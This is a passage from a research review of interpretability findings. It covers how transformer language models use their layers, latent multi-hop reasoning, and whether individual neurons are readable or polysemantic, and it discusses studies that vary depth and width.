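| Top five tokens start to match the final ones | 97% | 94% | 95% |

None of the three measures rises clearly with difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more of their depth either. But the measures give different estimates of how much depth is left over. The share of layers that only refine the prediction is more than a quarter by the first measure and about a twentieth by the third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable. For one small model, one of them put the effective depth at layer 1 on grade-school maths and at layer 24 on contest problems.

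Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for width. It is unclear how layers that hardly build on one another can still improve a model.

### Averaging and composition

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers make similar corrections and that their errors partly cancel.

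Averaging across layers is very different from composition, in which each layer needs the previous one's result. A network that follows a path of eight edges, one edge per layer, fails with seven layers and gains nothing from a ninth. If instead every layer estimates the same quantity with independent errors and the network averages the estimates, the expected squared error is proportional to $1/\ell$ for $\ell$ layers. Going from 32 layers to 64 halves it, and removing one of the 32 raises it by about 3%.

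To test this, Liu and colleagues split a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, into separate terms:

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-\alpha} + B\,\ell^{-\beta} + C\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $m$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. Fitting the constants and exponents to about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave $\beta = 1.2 \pm 0.3$ for depth. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the layers halves the depth term and leaves the others unchanged. The exponent for width was 0.98 ± 0.08, so by this fit depth and width reduce the loss at similar rates.

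The law alone doesn't establish averaging, so they also measured the angle by which each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The rest were mostly the first tokens of documents, which hardly changed in those layers. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, many simple tokens should have stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream by a smaller angle, roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

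Another possibility is that the layers move the stream along one smooth path in small steps. Liu and colleagues compared this with averaging by training toy networks of $\ell$ = 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the deep network's layers all had the same weights, that network followed a smooth path, and the error of well-trained imitators fell roughly as $1/\ell^3$. When its layers had independent random weights, the error fell as $1/\ell$, and the imitators' layers behaved like those of the language models. All the networks had the same width, so the fall in error was due to depth alone.

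Liu and colleagues say other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes one that depends on attention, which the toy networks lack. In that paper, one component of the error approaches its limit with fitted exponents between 0.98 and 0.99.

A model can also combine averaging with some composition. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a larger Pythia model uses one group of layers to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract "Seattle". Within each group, many layers may do much the same thing, so a model with dozens of layers might take only a few steps in sequence.

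If this account is right, a model with fewer layers would have less accurate features, because it would average fewer estimates. This loss of accuracy would not be due to having fewer sequential steps, since a wider layer could presumably average the same errors.

### Models that do adjust their depth

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports more variation in a test using short stories about family relations. The model has to combine two to ten relations, such as "brother" and "mother", to work out how two people are related. The researchers used the logit lens to find at which layer plausible answers appeared. They also used activation patching between stories that differ in one relation to trace how far information about that relation had travelled through the model.

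The evidence was limited in models without special training. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers for easy stories, and models generally took more layers to combine information across tokens for longer chains. The paper suggests that Hu and colleagues missed this because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, and the models used many more layers to combine relations. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations. When the researchers made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, while using about the same range of layers as before. The paper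 suggests that the fully fine-tuned models had no spare layers, and that ordinary language modelling limits which layers a model can use for reasoning. Early layers, for instance, have to assemble tokens into words.

Csordás and colleagues also found that later steps used more depth in small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference. These results suggest that the architecture permits deeper computation but that ordinary pretraining rarely produces it.

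Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied how the number of layers needed differs between tokens in four open models. They decoded intermediate layers with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. Predictions of words like "the" and "of" settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In an answer such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the other two.

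Some of this may reflect the lens, since a probe trained to match the final prediction will favour common words when it has little information. But independent evidence supports the broader pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the models first narrowed their predictions to the valid options and chose between them later, and swapping activations between tasks confirmed this order. These findings don't contradict Csordás and colleagues, because a token can take more layers to settle without needing a longer chain of intermediate results.

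### Two facts in one pass

To answer "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model must recall Mary Shelley and then her year of birth. These two steps should be easy for a model with dozens of layers, so questions like this are a good test of how much depth models can use. "Frankenstein" and "1797" may appear together in the training data often enough for a model to skip the middle step, so the test needs questions whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

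*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the middle step, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning. Both tasks involve the same number of steps, so a lack of layers can't fully explain the failure.

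*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested natural facts that rarely occur together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four facts. The figures for Gemini are less certain, because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some responses may have used hidden reasoning.

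For the Opus 4 and Gemini scores, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question. This filler raised Gemini's score on three facts from 18% to 34%. It gives the model more positions to work at in parallel but no more layers in sequence, so the model must have had enough layers for many of the questions it failed without the filler.

Recalling facts from the weights also seems harder than following the steps. When the prompt contained a table of all possible answers for each step, and repeated both the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two or three steps perfectly and four steps correctly more than 75% of the time.

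Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for the birth year of one of the later people. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

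### Facts in the wrong layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain one such failure in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on some questions that combine two of them. The model learned to answer new combinations if training questions had used the second fact as a second step, but it always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

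In the *Frankenstein* example, the model identifies Mary Shelley by layer 5. It can also look up her birth year, but it learned to do so in the lower layers, which have already run by then. When the question is about a single fact, the answer is ready by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into output, so they never needed to learn the lookup. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this limited role by showing that a linear map could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for single facts.

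The remedy was to run the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could look up any fact that the first could. The network still had eight layers in sequence. This looped model generalised to every type of two-fact question in the test. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the same obstacle "depth-local storage" and also overcome it with a looped design.

Looping may matter in the largest models too. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, with written reasoning switched off. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and identifies the inventor as the person Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the capital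 furthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also identified the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

The post describes Astra as a looped transformer whose serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Its author suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. According to the post, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than recurrence. Comparing the two models can't show whether recurrence caused the improvement, because they differ in many other ways.

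### Spare layers or unused ones

The weak second half of the layers suggests that models have depth to spare for predictions that take only a step or two, such as adding small numbers, so a shortage of depth seems unlikely to explain the features behind those predictions. It is much less convincing evidence of spare depth for longer chains of computation, where models with dozens of layers fail after a few steps.

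Models also do much better when they can write down their steps, which suggests that they don't have plenty of usable depth. In the path-finding tests by Xu and colleagues, models could not learn to search more than five steps in a single pass, but when they could write out the path, they learned to search 20 steps in only 20 training updates. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The length of tasks that models can do at this success rate without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. They attribute most of the improvement in models since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

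Training probably leaves much of the available depth unused, so the effective limit on sequential steps is far lower than the layer count. Such a limit could still push a model towards rough cues. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports something like this in questions that link several facts. Models don't recall the facts in strict order across layers, and context can make a later fact more likely before the model has worked through the earlier ones. This kind of recall influences the answer more in weaker models and on questions with more steps.

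But this kind of limit does not come from having too few layers. Adding layers did not help Xu and colleagues' small transformer search further, whereas reusing the existing layers fixed Zhang and colleagues' model. If a lack of usable steps causes entanglement, adding layers may leave it unchanged.

Unused depth could also make width scarcer. Csordás and colleagues point out that if the late layers work independently, all the information they need must already be in the residual stream at the same time, so they suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck. A model that needs all its features at once has to fit them into the same dimensions, which is when feature directions start to overlap, whereas building them in sequence would let it discard some intermediate results before computing others.

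## How entangled the neurons of large models are

A crowded residual stream makes feature directions overlap, but it doesn't force features to share neurons. Each neuron could still represent a single feature even though the neurons' outputs overlap. Until recently, most researchers thought that features shared neurons too.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces this view to observations of real networks. In 2013, researchers found that single neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, others counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. As recently as January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues based *NeuronScope*, a system for explaining neurons, on the premise that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models.

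In October 2026, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the most famous examples, and that most neurons in current models are readable as they are. Two studies published in November support parts of this hypothesis, and two replies question how broadly it applies.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responds strongly to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. To find out what such a neuron detects, researchers used to generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. This method can mislead because the image also includes details that merely help raise the activation. InceptionV1's training data contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images.

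Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the generated images activate the network much as real photographs do. They also looked at what makes the neuron's activation most negative. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces make its activation negative.

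The second example is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car in that combination of neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things facing the camera and pass the signal to separate circuits for cars and dogs.

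Both corrections depend on what counts as one feature. A neuron that responds to V shapes represents one feature if described by geometry, but several if described by objects. The geometric description is better if it predicts new cases, such as the fireboat. But later layers still need other neurons to distinguish a cat from a car.

### How a neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron starts to respond to something similar to what it first detected, and then to something similar to that. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last cases have almost nothing in common.

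Superposition would produce a different kind of mixture. It can pair any two features that are rarely active together, so unrelated features such as French text and pictures of bridges might share a neuron. Under recursive generalization, a researcher who traces how the neuron developed can explain why its cases belong together. That makes the neuron easier to understand, but the features still share it, so its activation alone isn't enough for a later layer to detect whether the text contains "do it yourself".

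If a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixtures, smaller networks should have more such mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found readable neurons in all of them. One neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller networks, while separate neurons responded to specific kinds in the larger ones.

A harsher test used a single layer, 3b, which has 480 neurons and no residual stream to carry information around it. Cammarata cut the layer to ten neurons and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten were readable but broader than the original neurons. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others covered most kinds of circle.

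So a shortage of width made features more approximate without mixing unrelated ones, which is evidence against one step in the argument from limited depth. A network that needs many rough detectors at once might instead merge similar ones when it runs out of neurons. However, layer 3b favours merging because its curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also dropped dense features without overlapping them. The comparison across network sizes is a better test because it includes late layers, where features such as types of car are rarer.

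The late layers of the original InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer had a clear meaning. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret, so a lack of neurons can't have been the main problem. The original may have had too few usable layers, since the improvements could have let late layers build on earlier ones in a way that the original's couldn't. Cammarata attributes the problem to poor learning in the late layers and did not test the number of layers separately.

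### What the 90% figure counts

For language models, Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. One neuron's strongest activations concern Donald Trump, and its weaker ones include MAGA hats and Trump's associates. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Mistakes in the tools can also make a neuron appear to have more uses than it does. The tool used to assess the *Titanic* neuron found what looked like unrelated uses, but in many of them the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".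 The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixture of uses when only strong activations were counted.

Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. The same year, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. Anthropic's model had one layer and Qwen3-32B has 64, so the difference is consistent with depth making neurons less entangled. But the tools, the scoring, the type of neuron and the size of the model also changed, and Cammarata attributes much of the improvement to better tools.

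Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the neurons look less entangled. A neuron that detects French when positive and tax law when negative has two clean poles, but it responds to two unrelated things. Toy networks with fewer dimensions than features similarly stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues count as superposition. The two poles of a neuron can be related, as V shapes and round shapes are, but a high share of clean poles doesn't establish that they usually are.

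### Removing weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea with Cammarata on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons, like those of Llama 3.1, are of a type called *SwiGLU*:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The neuron adds its activation $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)$ works as a gate. If $g \cdot x = 4$ and $u \cdot x = -2$, the gate is open and the activation is about −7.9. If $g \cdot x = -4$ instead, the activation is only about 0.14. A neuron can have two useful poles because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly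 negative when the gate is open.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average.

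A neuron's unrelated responses tend to appear when it activates weakly, and the model can mostly do without these weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. This doesn't rule out features sharing neurons. In the random-group method for computing ANDs, most neurons are also at zero on any one input, yet each is used for more than a thousand pairs of features.

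Tigges and colleagues looked for sharing directly by tracing which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or a main one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They say that some neurons are polysemantic, but that the number of modes is small.

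They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description that gets only the general topic right would often pass. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. Removing the neuron does damage, and the predicted values repaired 73% of the part that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions capture more than a list of familiar examples.

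### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect, so Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

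They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a model's output would change if each number in an internal vector changed slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts. The average links directions in the residual stream to words, so applying it to a neuron's vector $w$ shows which words the neuron promotes. For the "John" neuron, the useful direction is $-w$, because its gate is open only when the activation is negative.

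Shone and Dunlap used the lens to get their figure of about 1% or fewer for cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. Since $w$ is fixed, a neuron that served two features with different outputs would add some of both whenever it was active. The low figure is therefore evidence against that kind of sharing.

This test could miss two other kinds of entanglement. Unrelated features can share a neuron if they need the same output, as with "John". A neuron could also contribute a little to hundreds of outputs, as in the hand-built and trained circuits for AND. Its vector would then be a faint mixture in which no two concepts stand out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the lens's average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards them.

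Practical tests make it less likely that the readings are just labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used the neurons' vectors to steer models about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

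### More neurons in larger models

A model with readable neurons could still use far too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The other families showed the same trend:

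| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Depth accounts for part of the increase, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. But the number of neurons needed per layer still rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, so the extra layers evidently don't reduce the number needed in each one. The larger model is also much wider and predicts text better, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

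The group also corrected the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert intact. When its 512 neurons are included, their rule keeps 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%. When all the neurons are ranked together instead, about 12% are enough to stay within the same loss limit.

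The group also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons comes from sorting the tokens first. The neurons' strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

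These measurements are compatible with the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if every one had a clear purpose. The group was planning a separate study to test the 90% figure.

The number of neurons that matter also depends on what is measured. A model's overall loss reflects everything it does, from grammar to recalling facts, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Many researchers had adopted these separately trained networks because they thought neurons were too entangled to study.

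### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results may hold only for the kind of text used to obtain them. The post asks for tests on random strings of words, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation of a neuron is most useful if it predicts what happens in such unfamiliar cases.

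The objection matters especially for shared neurons, because features that share a neuron are probably rarely active together in ordinary text, which would make the sharing hard to see. If French and tax law shared a neuron, for example, the conflict might show up in a French tax return but in few other texts. Text with unusual combinations of topics would therefore be a better test for sharing than a larger sample of typical text.

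### Readable neurons in shared computations

A computation can involve many neurons even if nearly every neuron has a single function. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret the parts of the computation even though no single part contains the fact.

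Functions can be entangled in such a network without any neuron being polysemantic in its output. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to at least two unrelated facts. Weakening it to make a model forget the password tool would also weaken its support for the name of the Gospel's author, though other neurons might compensate. Reusing a neuron in this way reduces the number of neurons needed but not the number of sequential steps, and it doesn't require a shortage of layers.

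Even a clean set of neurons does not remove the overlap in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons on a typical token, about 53 times the 5,376 dimensions in its stream. The neurons' output directions must therefore overlap, as Linsefors expects, and this overlap can cause the kind of interference that Turner and colleagues found in their one-layer model.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to another layer, so most layers seem to use the same directions for the same concepts. If the residual stream stays the same width, each added layer writes more results into those directions, and overlap can increase with depth unless later layers erase information the model no longer uses.

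## Separating depth from other causes

If adding layers can increase overlap between features as well as reduce it, comparing a few deep and shallow models will not show what causes entanglement. Testing the effect of depth requires varying it while holding other factors fixed.

Suppose a clean solution to some task needs at least six layers, and researchers train networks with two to twelve layers on it. If too little depth causes entanglement, features should share neurons most in the networks with fewer than six layers. Sharing should fall as depth approaches six and then level off. For a task that needs nine layers, it should level off at nine. Depth should hardly matter in very wide networks, because under the limited-depth argument, features share neurons only when a layer has too few neurons to represent them separately.

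Changing depth alone is difficult. Going from 8 to 16 layers of the same width also doubles the number of neurons. Keeping the number of parameters equal instead means making every layer about 30% narrower, and narrow layers are the main rival explanation to limited depth. Training networks across a grid of depths and widths can separate the two effects. Very few experiments do this, and none of those below also counts how many features share each neuron.

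### Trading layers for width

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width. The models fell into twelve groups of equal size, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and within each group the deeper models were narrower. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly a model responds to small changes in its input, and how much its responses to different changes overlap. With $J$ as the model's Jacobian, they calculated

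$$G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J], \qquad F = \lVert G \rVert,$$

where the average is over texts and $F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $G$.

When two inputs each cause a response of length 1, $F$ is 1.41 if the responses are at right angles and 2 if they point the same way. If the responses are at right angles but each is 50% stronger, $F$ is 3.18. $F$ therefore depends on sensitivity as well as overlap, and Sun and colleagues say that it does not count features.

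Among models of the same size, those with a lower loss also had a lower $F$, with correlations of at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters upwards. Loss and $F$ were not linked at 1 and 1.6 million parameters. A model with four times the parameters did best with about 1.9 times the layers.

This comparison can't isolate depth, because the shallower models had wider layers, which could keep their features from overlapping. Little overlap in either a shallow, wide model or a deep, narrow one would be consistent with the argument from limited depth.

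### Depth and spurious cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, did train a grid of depths and widths, but measured reliance on spurious cues. They generated examples from two classes, each containing two hidden quantities, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. A feature's *predictivity* is how often its sign gives the correct class:

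$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)).$$

Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues varied availability in two ways. They could amplify a feature, or pass it through random layers that the network would have to undo. The depth experiment used only amplification, with the input

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in 100 dimensions. The core feature gave the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong.

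The shortcut carries information, so some use of it is sensible here. With these settings, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined *shortcut bias* as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. They measured reliance by comparing how closely the decisions followed each feature on a grid of 900 test points.

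The bias increased with the number of layers. Networks without a nonlinear function were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons produced a bias. A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear and ReLU networks.

This is the opposite of what a shortage of depth would predict, but the task was a weak test of that explanation. A single weighted sum can extract either feature, so even the shallowest network was deep enough. The graph experiments of Ye and colleagues covered the other case, in which a model too shallow for its training graphs learned to count edges. Together, the two results suggest that too few layers can leave a network unable to carry out the proper method, while more layers than the task needs can strengthen its bias toward whatever is easiest to extract.

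Later work mostly compares layers within one network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares image networks trained on skewed and clean data, and finds that spurious cues affect the whole network. Shallow layers contribute to the shortcut mostly by encoding the cue, and deep layers by forgetting the core feature.

Studies disagree about which layers share neurons among features the most. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) finds that a late group of layers in an image network is clearly more polysemantic than the group before it. For language models, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes evidence that early layers hold many features in superposition while middle layers have dedicated neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates that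 the number of features in a small Pythia model rises in the early layers, falls in the middle and then rises again. These differences concern a layer's position, not the total number of layers. A late layer could be more polysemantic because it handles more specific features, however deep the network is.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues held depth and width fixed and varied how the network got its weights. Their evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants at a time. These networks had irregular wiring, including connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues converted each one into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same picture, adding neurons to carry values through the layers that a connection had skipped. They then trained the same architecture from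 random weights to draw the same picture.

The depth, width and types of neuron therefore matched exactly. The architecture could also hold a tidy solution, because the evolved weights are one. The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct patterns of activation across all its neurons. The trained network could have represented the skull in the same way, but it learned a patchwork in which the two halves of the face became symmetrical only at the output. A lack of layers or neurons didn't make a tidy solution impossible, but it could still have made one harder to find, since the converted network is the smallest of its kind that can hold the evolved solution.

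Kumar and colleagues tested the organisation directly by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. One weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The evolved apple network has a weight that swings the stem from side to side, whereas in the trained one the stem changes whenever the apple's size does.

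The trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still lost its structure. Networks with only ReLU neurons were also disorganised.

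The remaining difference is the route to the solution. In the evolved skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, well before anything that looked like a skull, and every later picture inherited it. The trained network was optimised directly for the finished picture and learned the two sides separately. A 2011 experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the use of gradients. When researchers gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder picture as its goal, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

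Gradient training can also do better with a different objective and no added layers, and that improvement is hard to attribute to depth. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first for activations that were hard to compress. A butterfly-drawing network trained this way had visibly more regular neurons. In a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97, the method cut the median number of training steps before the network could solve new problems from 98,000 to 8,000. Some versions of the penalty worked badly, and in two of them only one run in eight learned to solve new problems within the allotted steps.

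### The same pictures with more and fewer layers

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, used the same pictures and varied the depth by adding or removing up to three layers, leaving the other settings unchanged. After training, they pruned neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. They then nudged each remaining weight and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The network's score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes.

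For each of three pictures, the score peaked at one depth and dropped quickly in shallower and deeper networks. The best depth differed between pictures and tended to be greater for more detailed ones. This is the closest thing to a direct test of depth, and the drop in shallower networks is what we would expect if they had too few layers.

Limited depth would not explain the drop in deeper networks, because the score should level off once a network has enough layers. Deep networks without residual connections are hard to train, which may be why the late layers of the original InceptionV1 were so hard to interpret. The test could also lower the scores of deeper networks, because a small change to an early weight passes through more layers before it reaches the picture.

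The same experiments also point to causes besides depth. A better optimiser raised the skull's score from 0.05 to at least 0.18. Wiring also mattered. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's pattern of connections and retrained the remaining weights, many neurons became symmetrical. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods all scored zero.

The link between detail and depth is also imprecise. Do and colleagues count a prediction of the best depth as successful if it falls within six layers of the true value, twice as far as the depth experiment went in either direction. The score also measures entangled functions, not whether features share neurons or directions.

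### From pictures to large models

The findings from these networks may not generalise, because each network learned a single picture, and one cannot tell from a single picture that the two halves of a skull should move together. A network trained on thousands of skulls might learn the symmetry because using it would be more efficient. Kumar and colleagues propose that experiment, but think more examples might only produce more patchwork.

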